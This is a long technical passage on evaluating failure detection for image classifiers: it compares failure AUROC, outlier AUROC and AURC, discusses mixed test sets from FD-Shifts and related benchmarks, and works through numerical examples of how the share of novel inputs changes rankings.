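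On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beats softmax by 0.7 points on outlier AUROC but loses by 2.8 points on failure AUROC, even though novel images count as inputs to reject in both tests. To explain this, Yang and colleagues split the test images into novel, misclassified and correctly classified groups and compared how the two scores ranked each group. The novel images had nearly the same ranks under both scores, and softmax ranked the correct predictions slightly higher. The maximum logit differed mainly in ranking the misclassified images higher, which Yang and colleagues note is the opposite of what a failure filter should do.

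The method with the higher outlier AUROC can even be worse at detecting both kinds of failure. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares the softmax baseline with a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how close an input's features lie to those of training images. Softmax was better at separating correct predictions from misclassified inputs (AUROC 84.75% against 63.15%) and from novel inputs (90.72% against 89.13%). By the second identity, softmax therefore has the higher failure AUROC for every mix of misclassified and novel inputs. The nearest-neighbour score still had the higher outlier AUROC, 87.93%, because it ranked even misclassified inputs above novel ones 83.96% of the time.

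The FD-Shifts study allows a more direct check, because Jaeger and colleagues ranked their scores on novel inputs twice, once by outlier AUROC and once after removing the misclassified inputs, which leaves only P(correct > novel). One test used iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from camera traps, with 40% of the classes held out as novel. Of nine scores for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, predictive entropy ranked seventh by outlier AUROC but first once the misclassified inputs were removed. The maximum logit averaged over dropout runs ranked first by outlier AUROC but eighth after the removal.

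When the same type of network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the novel images came from CIFAR-100, all nine scores kept the same rank. The first identity predicts this difference. The CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified more than 98% of ordinary test images, so misclassified inputs had almost no weight in the outlier AUROC. Networks trained on all of iWildCam's classes correctly classified only about 70%.

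### When a method changes the classifier

When scores share a classifier, as most of those compared so far do, the failure AUROC compares them fairly for a given mix of failures. The comparison is no longer fair when a method changes the classifier, because each method is then evaluated on its own set of failures.

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 known inputs right, and its failure AUROC on those inputs is 0.80. A new training method makes it fail on 100 more inputs, picked at random from those it used to get right, and gives all 100 the lowest confidence scores. Every correct prediction scores higher than these new errors, so the failure AUROC rises to (200 × 0.80 + 100 × 1)/300, or 0.87. But accuracy has dropped from 80% to 70%, and the scores are no better at separating the original 200 errors from correct predictions.

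Jaeger and colleagues make the same argument with three hypothetical methods that output identical confidence scores for the same photos of apes and bears. The methods affect the classifier's training differently, so the failure labels differ, and the method that lowers accuracy gets the best failure AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues note a similar problem with average precision, another ranking measure, when failures are the positive class. It is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier gets many inputs wrong.

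Their real example is ConfidNet, the second network that estimates the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its designers reported a better failure AUROC for it than for the softmax score averaged over dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result but also found that averaging over dropout runs made the classifier more accurate. Their results for convolutional networks, averaged over five training runs, include AURC, for which lower is better.

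| Test inputs | Method | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout-averaged softmax | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout-averaged softmax | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | ConfidNet | 55.0% | 78.4% | 232 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | Dropout-averaged softmax | 56.8% | 78.4% | 217 |
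| CIFAR-100, corrupted | ConfidNet | 44.9% | 84.6% | 290 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Dropout-averaged softmax | 48.8% | 82.1% | 269 |

On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet is better at ranking its classifier's errors, but dropout averaging makes about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images. AURC accounts for both effects, and dropout averaging scores about 8% better on it. On CIFAR-10 the difference is under 2%, too small to be conclusive. The clearest example is in the rows for new subtypes, where the two methods have the same failure AUROC but the more accurate classifier has the lower AURC.

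The choice of measure also affects the wider ranking. Among the 12 methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested on these networks, ConfidNet came first by failure AUROC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but fourth and sixth by AURC.

These figures show only that the two systems, as tested, rank differently once the classifier's own errors count. They don't prove that ConfidNet is a poor score. An engineer could in principle attach such a network to the dropout-averaged classifier, and the figures don't measure how well that would work.

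The outlier AUROC has the same weakness, since accuracy appears in the first identity. If the classifier behind method A became 90% accurate and the three probabilities stayed the same, method A's outlier AUROC would rise from 0.828 to 0.864. *One Model, Many Behaviors* mentions an earlier suggestion that this could be why more accurate classifiers tend to do better in outlier tests, since the scores separate correct predictions from novel inputs but often confuse misclassified inputs with novel ones.

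### Why reporting both figures doesn't settle the ranking

The common compromise of reporting both AUROC figures works badly when they disagree, as they did for the two CIFAR-100 networks that Li, Sha and colleagues trained. Even a higher score on both isn't quite conclusive, because a higher P(misclassified > novel) can offset a lower P(correct > novel) in the outlier AUROC.

Taking the mean gives a single ranking, but with weights that nobody chose. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the mean of the known-class failure AUROC and the outlier AUROC is:

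0.5 × P(correct > misclassified) + 0.4 × P(correct > novel) + 0.1 × P(misclassified > novel)

The last term still favours confidence in wrong answers. The other weights depend on the classifier's accuracy, not on how often novel inputs occur or how much harm they do. In the worked example the mean ranks the methods correctly, with 0.854 for A and 0.788 for B, but only because A's advantage on misclassified inputs is so large.

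Xia and Bouganis report a better pair of figures, P(correct > misclassified) and P(correct > novel). Neither figure improves when the filter becomes more confident in wrong answers. Their mean equals the failure AUROC for a test set with equal numbers of misclassified and novel inputs. The assumption of equal numbers is at least clear, although it may not fit the system's actual use.

Energy's AUROC was 8.36 points lower than softmax's on misclassified inputs and 1.06 points higher on average across the nine novel datasets. On a test set that drew equally from all nine, energy would have the higher failure AUROC only if novel inputs made up more than about 89% of failures. At a 19% error rate on known classes, that requires roughly three novel inputs for every two known ones. Few operators would expect so many, but one who did would have reason to choose energy. Xia and Bouganis saw similar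 crossovers when they measured risk directly. The softmax baseline was best when misclassified inputs dominated, and other scores caught up as novel inputs became more common or were penalized more heavily, though energy stayed behind softmax in most of the settings they tried.

When an evaluator pools the inputs, the sizes of the datasets determine how much each kind of failure counts. In FD-Shifts, for example, the CIFAR-10 test set has 9,000 images, of which a typical convolutional network mislabels about 500. The set of house numbers used as novel input has 26,032. If an evaluator joined the two sets unchanged, novel images would make up 98% of the failures, and the misclassified ones would hardly affect the failure AUROC. The evaluator therefore still has to choose the proportions before computing the score.

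If the methods also change the classifier, the comparison has to account for accuracy too. Jaeger and colleagues accept that reporting accuracy next to the failure AUROC makes the effect visible, but they point out that combining the two into one ranking is "nontrivial". There is no natural way to decide how much AUROC should count relative to accuracy.

### What the separate figures are good for

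The separate figures are still useful for finding out why a filter fails. A low P(correct > misclassified) means the score is poor at spotting errors on known classes, and a low P(correct > novel) means it is poor at spotting new classes. These problems can need different remedies, and a pooled figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Xia and Bouganis used the figures this way to check their own score, which adds information about unusual features to a softmax-based score. They wanted to improve detection of novel inputs without weakening detection of misclassified ones. In one version, the AUROC between correct predictions and novel inputs rose from 91.81% to 93.36%, while the AUROC between correct and misclassified inputs fell by less than 0.2 points. A pooled figure would have shown an improvement, but not how little the detection of misclassified inputs had worsened.

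P(misclassified > novel) is still useful when the aim is to find new classes and collect training images for them. Misclassified apes and bears are then unwanted, so the outlier AUROC is a reasonable measure. The probability also shows whether the same score could sort rejected inputs that need different handling. For method A it is 0.54, so the score separates misclassified from novel inputs only slightly better than chance.

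## Building the mixed test set

Giving a filter one score for both kinds of failure requires a test set with both misclassified and novel inputs, and the evaluator has to decide how many of each to include. FD-Shifts supplies most of the images. It tests classifiers, each trained on one of six datasets, on ordinary, shifted and novel images, but it reports these tests in separate columns, none of which mixes misclassified and novel inputs.

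### The test images in FD-Shifts

Three of the training datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which has small pictures of house numbers sorted into the ten digits. Researchers built the other three to measure how well classifiers perform when the data changes. CAMELYON-17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, iWildCam contains the camera-trap photographs mentioned earlier, and BREEDS-Entity-13 sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad classes such as "garment" and "equipment". The table has a seventh row for a second version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes.

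| Training dataset | Training images | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images | Other shifted images | Novel images from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9,000 | 750,000 | – | 46,032 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 9,000 | 750,000 | – | 46,032 |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 38,000 | – | – | 11,400 | – |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 25,032 | – | – | 30,000 |
| iWildCam | 129,809 | 7,154 | – | 42,791 | – |
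| CAMELYON-17 | 302,436 | 32,560 | – | 85,054 | – |
| BREEDS-Entity-13 | 157,120 | 9,000 | – | 167,592 | – |

The ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images. Jaeger and colleagues set aside another 1,000 tuning images for each of the six datasets, and the table leaves these images out.

The corrupted images show 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, at five intensities, so each original has 75 damaged versions. The total of 750,000 implies 10,000 originals rather than 9,000, so it seems to include damaged copies of the 1,000 tuning images. A careful evaluator would leave those copies out. The test can also be much smaller. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reused the benchmark with only 75,000 corrupted images, an average of 1,000 for each kind and intensity.

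The other shifted images come from new hospitals, new camera sites or new subtypes of a class. In the broad-class version of CIFAR-100, for example, each class has five subtypes. The classifier trains on four, and the fifth is held out for testing. Jaeger and colleagues dropped one of the 20 classes, "vehicles 2", because it overlapped with "vehicles 1". The remaining 19 classes each have one held-out subtype of 600 images, which gives the 11,400 in the table.

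Classifiers still label most of these shifted images correctly. The convolutional network's accuracy falls from 94.0% to 73.9% on tissue from new hospitals, from 92.7% to 63.6% on new BREEDS subtypes, and only from 76.2% to 73.2% at new camera sites. But the CIFAR-10 network makes about 57 errors on 1,000 ordinary images and about 272 on 1,000 corrupted ones, so evaluators also need to choose the share of shifted images in a mixed test deliberately.

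Jaeger and colleagues mostly take novel inputs from a different dataset than the one the classifier was trained on. CIFAR-100 images are near novel inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and CIFAR-10 images are near novel inputs for a CIFAR-100 classifier. For both classifiers, the far novel inputs are house numbers from SVHN and images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. The last column of the table combines several of these sources (46,032 is 26,032 house numbers plus two sets of 10,000), but each test uses only one. SVHN and iWildCam also have near novel tests in which the classifier trains on 60% of the classes and the other 40% are novel. Each of the five training runs holds out a different random selection of classes.

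Whether an image is shifted or novel depends on the classifier's list of classes. Suppose an evaluator holds out the tulips in CIFAR-100. A tulip is a shifted input for a classifier that learned "flowers" from roses, poppies, orchids and sunflowers, because "flowers" is still the right answer. The same tulip is a novel input for a classifier that learned to tell roses from poppies, because every answer it can give is wrong. FD-Shifts uses held-out CIFAR-100 classes as shifted inputs, while Kim and colleagues use them as novel ones. Kim and colleagues also point out that a classifier that separates dogs from cats can handle an unfamiliar breed of dog, but a classifier of breeds should reject it.

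### What the novel-class columns leave out

The novel-class results in FD-Shifts aren't pooled results, though they look like them, because Jaeger and colleagues first remove every known-class input that the classifier gets wrong. They do this to keep the focus on new classes.

The published accuracies confirm that misclassified images were removed from the mixed test set. The CIFAR-10 network labels about 8,490 of the 9,000 ordinary test images correctly. With the errors removed and 26,032 house-number images added, accuracy should be 8,490/34,522, or 24.6%, which matches the published figure. Keeping the errors would give 24.2%.

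Removing the classifier's errors from the test also makes them count for less. Suppose a test has 1,000 known-class and 1,000 novel inputs, and a training method lowers the classifier's accuracy on known classes from 80% to 70%. If the errors stay in, overall accuracy falls from 40% to 35%. If the evaluator removes them, it falls only from 44.4% to 41.2%, because they no longer count as failures. Jaeger and colleagues are right that accuracy still affects the result, but the effect is weaker.

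An evaluator can calculate a pooled failure AUROC from the published figures because the ordinary and novel-class tests use the same correct predictions. For the CIFAR-10 network, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 93.7% against misclassified inputs and 95.8% against house numbers. With equal numbers of each, the pooled figure is the average, about 94.8%. This doesn't work for shifted images because their correct predictions are a different group, and the separate AUROCs don't show how often a correct prediction on an ordinary image scores higher than an error on a shifted one. To include shifted images in the pool, the evaluator needs the individual scores.

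### Test sets that keep every failure

Kim and colleagues built two test sets that keep the misclassified inputs. For the smaller one, they randomly chose two classes from each of the 20 broad groups in CIFAR-100. These 40 classes are known, and the other 60 are near novel. The far novel inputs are scenes, house numbers, textures and random noise.

The larger set uses 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones. Kim and colleagues found near novel classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. For example, "can opener" is a near novel class because it and the known class "plunger" both come under "hand tool". The far novel inputs are pictures of food, objects and places from three other collections.

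| | CIFAR set | ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|
| Known-class test images | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Near novel images | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Far novel images | 23,640 | 24,792 |
| Novel share of the whole set | 88% | 78% |
| Images misclassified by the standard network | about 1,020 | about 1,890 |
| Misclassified share of all failures | 3% | 5% |

The last row shows a weakness in the design. Misclassified inputs make up so few of the failures that they hardly affect a pooled ranking measure. A third of the novel images in the CIFAR set are random noise, which few deployed classifiers will receive. Results on noise are also unstable. Over five training runs, the softmax baseline's AUROC against noise had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the near novel images. Kim and colleagues report each kind of failure separately, which lets readers see these problems, but the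 pooled score gives noise more weight than any other source.

Xia and Bouganis instead set the proportions explicitly, drawing each test input from the training distribution with probability α and from a novel distribution with probability 1 − α. The share α covers all known-class inputs, including those the classifier mislabels. An α of 0.9 means that one input in ten is novel.

The evaluator can use the same collection of images for every value of α. For example, with 9,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 26,032 images of house numbers as the novel inputs, α = 0.9 means the house numbers should count as 1,000 images in total. The evaluator can draw 1,000 of them at random, preferably several times because the result will vary with the draw. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep them all and give each a weight of 1,000/26,032, or about 0.038, in every count. Weighting uses all the data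 and avoids the extra random variation from drawing a subset.

It is better to fix α than the share of failures that are misclassified inputs. α describes the stream of inputs and can be the same for every method, whereas the number of misclassified inputs depends on the classifier. If an evaluator kept misclassified inputs at half of all failures, a less accurate classifier would get a different test set from a more accurate one.

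### How the novel share can reverse a ranking

Suppose a classifier labels 800 known-class inputs correctly and 200 wrongly, and an evaluator has two confidence scores for it, E and F. Score E ranks a correct prediction above a misclassified input with probability 0.88 and above a novel input with probability 0.80. For score F, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.90. As before, each score's pooled failure AUROC is the average of its two probabilities, weighted by the number of failures of each kind.

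| Novel inputs added | α | Failure AUROC of E | Failure AUROC of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| 160 | 0.86 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.816 | 0.880 |

E is clearly better with 50 novel inputs and F is clearly better with 800, although neither score has changed. E leads by 0.08 on the 200 misclassified inputs and F leads by 0.10 on the novel ones, so they are level at 160 novel inputs, where 0.08 × 200 = 0.10 × 160.

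The crossover also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier made only 100 errors on the 1,000 known-class inputs and the probabilities stayed the same, F would catch up at 80 novel inputs. So when the classifier is accurate, even a small share of novel inputs can change the ranking.

In the CIFAR-10 results of Jaeger and colleagues, which score detects failures better depends on the share of novel inputs in the test set. The softmax baseline has an AUROC of 93.7% against misclassified inputs, and the maximum logit has 92.6%. Against house numbers, which are the novel inputs, softmax has 95.8% and the maximum logit 97.6%. The network makes about 510 errors on 9,000 images, so the two scores would be equal with roughly 300 house numbers, or about 3% of the inputs. Joining the two full datasets would make house numbers 74% of the inputs, and the maximum logit would have a clearly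 higher AUROC. An operator who expects one novel input in a hundred would have reason to prefer softmax.

Xia and Bouganis point out that users are likely to know very little about α, which is a good reason to test several values rather than accept whatever value the dataset sizes produce. That value varies widely. In the FD-Shifts tests that use another dataset as the novel one, novel images make up from 29% of the inputs (for an SVHN classifier) to 79% (for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with SVHN images). These figures are for the convolutional networks with the softmax baseline.

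### How the novel share limits the best possible score

The share of novel inputs also determines how low AURC can go. Suppose a perfect confidence score for the CIFAR-10 network were tested on the network's 8,490 correct predictions and the 26,032 house numbers. As the threshold falls, the filter accepts all the correct predictions first, so it makes no errors until coverage reaches about 25%. Every input it accepts after that is a house number and counts as an error. At full coverage, 75% of the accepted predictions are wrong. AURC averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage, so even the perfect score gets about 409 (multiplied by 1,000, as is usual).

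The same applies to AUGRC, the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, which divides accepted errors by all test inputs instead of only the accepted ones. Its minimum here is about 284. The table compares such minimums, calculated from the image counts and accuracy, with the softmax baseline's reported scores. The AURC scores come from Jaeger and colleagues, and the AUGRC scores come from Traub and colleagues.

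| Test for the CIFAR-10 network | Failures in the test | Minimum AURC | Softmax AURC | Minimum AUGRC | Softmax AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 6% | 1.6 | 5.62 | 1.6 | 4.93 |
| Correct predictions and CIFAR-100 | 54% | 183 | 226 | 146 | 166 |
| Correct predictions and house numbers | 75% | 409 | 429 | 284 | 291 |

On the house numbers, about 95% of the softmax baseline's AURC is unavoidable for this network and test set, so small differences between methods can matter more than they seem to. The maximum logit's AURC of 421 is only 2% lower than softmax's 429, but it is 12 above the minimum, compared with 20 for softmax.

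Comparing columns is even riskier. The network's confidence is more reliable on house numbers than on CIFAR-100 images. Predictive entropy, whose AURC is nearly the same as softmax's in both tests, separates correct predictions from house numbers with an AUROC of 96.4%, and from CIFAR-100 images with 92.0%. The house-number test still has the higher AURC, 429 compared with 226, because it contains 26,032 novel images instead of 10,000.

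Removing the misclassified inputs barely changes the minimum AURC for the house-number test. Putting the 510 errors back would raise it only from 409 to 414. Also reducing the house-number images to the equivalent of 1,000 (α = 0.9) would lower it to about 12.

The test sets of Kim and colleagues also have high minimum AURCs. Their CIFAR network with the softmax baseline has an AURC of 75 on known classes alone and 773 on the full mixture. About 697 of the 773 is unavoidable given the numbers of images.

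### Choosing the proportions

An evaluator who knows roughly what share of inputs will be novel should test at that share, one lower and one higher. An operator expecting 5% might use 1%, 5% and 20%. If the ranking of two methods reverses within that range, the share at which it reverses is more useful than either ranking, because the operator can judge whether the system is likely to receive a larger or smaller share of novel inputs. An evaluator with no estimate can still report results over a wide range, and one method may be better throughout.

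The evaluator must also decide how much weight to give each source of novel inputs. If near novel images come from a small dataset and far ones from a large dataset, the far ones will dominate unless the evaluator reweights them. Equal weight for each source is a reasonable default, but a classifier of animal photographs will probably meet more animals outside its classes than house numbers, and its test should weight them accordingly. The evaluator should fix all these proportions before seeing any results and use the same ones for every method.

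### Checking that novel inputs are novel

A dataset used for novel inputs can contain known classes by accident. Kim and colleagues found that 42 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes overlap with classes in CIFAR-100. For example, Tiny ImageNet has "bullet train" and CIFAR-100 has "train". A CIFAR-100 classifier that labels a bullet train as a train is right, but a test that treats all of Tiny ImageNet as novel counts the answer as a failure and penalizes any confidence score that rates it highly. FD-Shifts uses all 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images as novel inputs for CIFAR-100, so about a fifth of them may be affected.

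Kim and colleagues checked class names against the WordNet tree. For their ImageNet set, they removed a class from the far novel data if its name, or a close relative of it in the tree, matched an ImageNet class. They also counted names as matching if they differed only by plurals, spacing or abbreviation, such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee". Only 32 of 101 food classes, 45 of 256 object classes and 82 of 365 place classes remained.

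Checking names can still miss images of known classes. Xia and Bouganis later left out several novel datasets, including some from Kim and colleagues' benchmark, after finding such images in them. It is worth looking at the pictures too, starting with the images labeled novel that receive the highest confidence, since these mistakes are likely to be concentrated there.

The same inspection is useful for known classes. Jaeger and colleagues looked at the most confident errors and found that several had doubtful labels. One picture in the broad-class CIFAR-100 test showed both fish and people, and each is a valid class. One BREEDS image showed a bird in front of a monitor, and monitors belong to the class "equipment". Confident errors are rare, so a few bad labels can make up a large part of them.

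Image processing can also make novel inputs easier to detect. Many researchers have used a resized version of LSUN, a collection of scene images, as novel data for CIFAR classifiers. Kim and colleagues point out that faulty resizing left artificial noise in these images, so a method can detect them from the noise alone. The Mahalanobis score had a published AUROC of 98.2% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and this version of LSUN as the novel data. When Kim and colleagues resized the original images properly and tested them against their 40 known classes, the AUROC fell to 51.76%, about the level of guessing. The known classes differ between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Kim and colleagues found the same noise in the downsampled Tiny ImageNet. FD-Shifts uses a ready-made small version of that dataset from an earlier outlier-detection project, so its results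 on that data may have the same problem.

### Keeping tuning data separate

Some methods work best when developers tune their settings on examples of novel inputs, and some train on such examples directly. According to Kim and colleagues, some earlier researchers tuned settings on samples from the same novel dataset they then used for testing. Developers can't do this in practice, because they don't have samples of the novel inputs their system will encounter.

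Kim and colleagues therefore provide a separate set of outside images for training and tuning. For the CIFAR set, these come from the 158 Tiny ImageNet classes left after the overlap check. For the ImageNet set, they come from 394 ImageNet classes that are neither known nor in the near novel test. This keeps the test classes out of training and tuning, but the near novel classes also come from ImageNet. A method tuned on the 394 classes may therefore do better on the near novel test than it would on images from a completely different source.

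Jaeger and colleagues tune without novel inputs, choosing settings such as the payoff in DeepGamblers by AURC on the 1,000 ordinary images they set aside. An operator can also set the threshold without novel inputs. Xia and Bouganis, for example, suggest using labelled known-class images to find the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

The comparison can include methods that need outside images if it clearly identifies them. Kim and colleagues mark both the best result overall and the best among methods that did not train on outside images. The distinction matters because the benefit of outside images can depend on which ones a developer has. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training on outside images lowered one method's accuracy on known classes by 1.6 percentage points in the CIFAR set and raised it by 2.1 points in the ImageNet set.

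## Computing the area under the risk-coverage curve

AURC needs only a confidence score and a failure label for each input, so it can summarize in one number a test set that includes misclassified, shifted and novel inputs. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed it in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) because researchers had no agreed way to measure how well a confidence score ranks predictions. Jaeger and colleagues later made it the main measure in FD-Shifts.

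### Selective risk at each coverage

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions:

selective risk = accepted failures / accepted inputs

AURC averages this over all levels of coverage:

1. Sort the test inputs by confidence, highest first.
2. Accept the first input and record the selective risk, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Accept the next input and record the new selective risk. Repeat until no inputs are left.
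4. Average the recorded risks.

Suppose a test set has ten inputs: six correctly classified, two misclassified and two novel. Method P places the four failures at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10, and method Q places them at ranks 3, 6, 8 and 10. It doesn't matter which of the failures are novel.

| Coverage | Failures accepted by P | Selective risk of P | Failures accepted by Q | Selective risk of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
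| 0.1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.143 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.250 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.400 | 4 | 0.400 |
| **Average (AURC)** | | **0.358** | | **0.251** |

Q has the lower AURC, so it ranks first. But P is worse only at coverages of 0.1 and 0.2, where the filter rejects at least 80% of inputs. P is better from 0.6 to 0.8. An operator who plans to accept at least 60% of inputs could average only the last five rows, which gives 0.259 for P and 0.345 for Q.

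In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out that AURC can't show when two risk-coverage curves cross. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) give an example from ImageNet in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and a better AURC than a small vision transformer, but no threshold raises its accuracy above 95%, while the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. An operator who needs a particular accuracy should therefore also compare the largest coverage at which each system achieves it.

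### How much each rank counts

A failure at rank *t* is among the accepted inputs at every step from *t* to *N*, where *N* is the number of test inputs. At step *k* it adds 1/*k* to the selective risk. Averaging over all *N* steps gives its total contribution to AURC:

weight of a failure at rank *t* = (1/*N*) × (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

AURC is the sum of these weights over all the failures. With ten inputs, the weights are:

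| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

The failure at rank 1 contributes 0.293 of P's AURC of 0.358, or 82%. Moving a failure from rank *t* to rank *t* + 1 lowers AURC by 1/(*N* × *t*), so swapping P's first two inputs would lower it by 0.1, while swapping the inputs at ranks 7 and 8 would change it by 0.014. Because of these steep weights, Q has a better AURC than P, even though P has the higher failure AUROC (0.75 against 0.71) and the same accuracy. AUGRC corrects this fault.

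The top rank still matters a great deal in a large test set. On the 9,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a failure at rank 1, the most confident image, adds 1.08 to AURC (multiplied by 1,000, as in FD-Shifts). A failure at rank 100 adds 0.50, and one at rank 4,500 adds 0.08. A single wrong label at rank 1 could therefore account for almost a fifth of the softmax baseline's total AURC of 5.62. This matters in practice because the most confident errors in FD-Shifts included several images with doubtful labels.

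In a large test set, the most confident tenth of the inputs carries about a third of the total weight, and the less confident half carries about 15%. The weights always add up to 1, so if the failures fall at random ranks, AURC equals the error rate on average. The error rate for the ten inputs above is 0.4, so P is only slightly better than chance by this measure.

### The best attainable AURC

As the house-number test showed, even a perfect confidence score has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes errors. With such a score, selective risk stays at zero until coverage reaches the classifier's accuracy, acc. Every input the filter accepts after that is a failure, so once it has accepted a further share *x* of the inputs, selective risk is *x*/(acc + *x*).

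The best attainable AURC is the area under this last part of the curve, from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 − acc. Since *x*/(acc + *x*) equals 1 − acc/(acc + *x*), the integral is:

best AURC = (1 − acc) − acc × [ln(1) − ln(acc)] = (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc)

Accuracy here means the share of correct predictions in the whole test set, including any novel inputs. For the house-number test, where accuracy is 24.6%, the formula gives the minimum of 409 given earlier (again multiplied by 1,000).

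The formula treats the curve as continuous, which works well for large test sets. Geifman and colleagues compared it with the exact sum for a CIFAR-100 network on 10,000 images and got 0.04800 and 0.04802. The formula is less accurate with only ten inputs, where the exact minimum for P and Q is 0.113 but the formula gives 0.094.

### Excess and normalized AURC

Geifman and colleagues subtract the best attainable value from AURC to get excess AURC, which is 0.245 for P and 0.138 for Q. A perfect ranking has an excess AURC of zero, whatever the classifier's accuracy. They wanted a measure that researchers could compare across problems.

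Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, as Galil and colleagues show with two classifiers that give every prediction the same confidence. Neither score contains information, so a pure measure of ranking should give both the same value. But excess AURC is about 0.32 for the classifier with 20% accuracy and about 0.18 for the one with 80% accuracy. The AURC of an uninformative score equals the error rate, 1 − acc, so subtracting the best possible AURC leaves −acc × ln(acc), which changes with accuracy.

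Normalized AURC, which Cattelan and Silva introduced, divides the excess by this largest expected value:

normalized AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (error rate − best AURC)

A perfect ranking now scores 0 and an uninformative one scores 1 at any accuracy. P scores 0.85 and Q scores 0.48. Accuracy still has some effect between these two extremes. Suppose a confidence score can't distinguish half of the failures from correct predictions but ranks the other half below everything else. Its failure AUROC is 0.75 at any accuracy, but the other measures change with accuracy.

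| Accuracy | AURC | Best AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.220 | 0.68 |

Normalization removes most of the effect when the classifier is usually right. It works less well on a pooled test set with many novel inputs, where accuracy can be very low.

For one classifier on one test set, excess and normalized AURC rank confidence scores exactly as AURC does, because they only shift and rescale it by constants. Traub and colleagues point out that normalization therefore doesn't fix the heavy weight on the top ranks. Normalization is more useful for comparing scores across classifiers. Cattelan and Silva tested simple changes to the confidence score on 84 ImageNet networks and reduced normalized AURC by up to 62% without retraining. With one such change, EfficientNet-V2-XL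 reached 98% accuracy at 55.3% coverage, whereas it previously couldn't exceed 95%.

### Why AURC suits a pooled test set

AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare a softmax probability with a Mahalanobis distance or the output of a second network. It also counts the classifier's own errors. In the earlier example, a training method improved its failure AUROC by causing 100 extra low-confidence errors. AURC would get worse there because selective risk would be at least as high at every coverage and clearly higher at full coverage.

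Jaeger and colleagues explain this by comparing AURC with average precision, another ranking measure. When correct predictions are the positive class, average precision adds a term only when the filter accepts a correct prediction. A perfect ranking therefore gets the maximum score no matter how many failures come after the last correct prediction. AURC adds a term for every accepted input, so failures raise it even when the confidence score separates them perfectly from correct predictions.

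Galil and colleagues see this sensitivity to accuracy as a weakness. They imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time but gives every prediction the same confidence. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones, so an investor could follow its confident predictions without losing. The first model's AURC is 0.05, while the second's is 0.23, according to the formula for a perfect ranking. They also argue that one cannot tell from an improvement in AURC whether the classifier or its confidence score got better.

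Each position suits a different purpose. Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet networks of very different accuracy and wanted to isolate the quality of their confidence scores. Someone choosing a complete system needs to count all the errors it would let through, whichever part causes them. Raw AURC is better for that, with accuracy and failure AUROC reported alongside to explain the result. If the investor cares only about low coverage, selective risk at that coverage is the direct measure.

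The calculation also works when the evaluator has weighted the novel inputs, for example by counting each house number as 0.038 of an image. Selective risk is then the total weight of the accepted failures divided by the total weight of the accepted inputs. The final average weights each recorded risk by the weight of the input just accepted, because a plain average would again count each house number as a full image.

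### Tied scores and the missing endpoint

Sorting inputs by score gives a single order only if every score is different, but many methods give several inputs a score of exactly 0 or 1, sometimes only because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that two earlier programs handled such ties badly.

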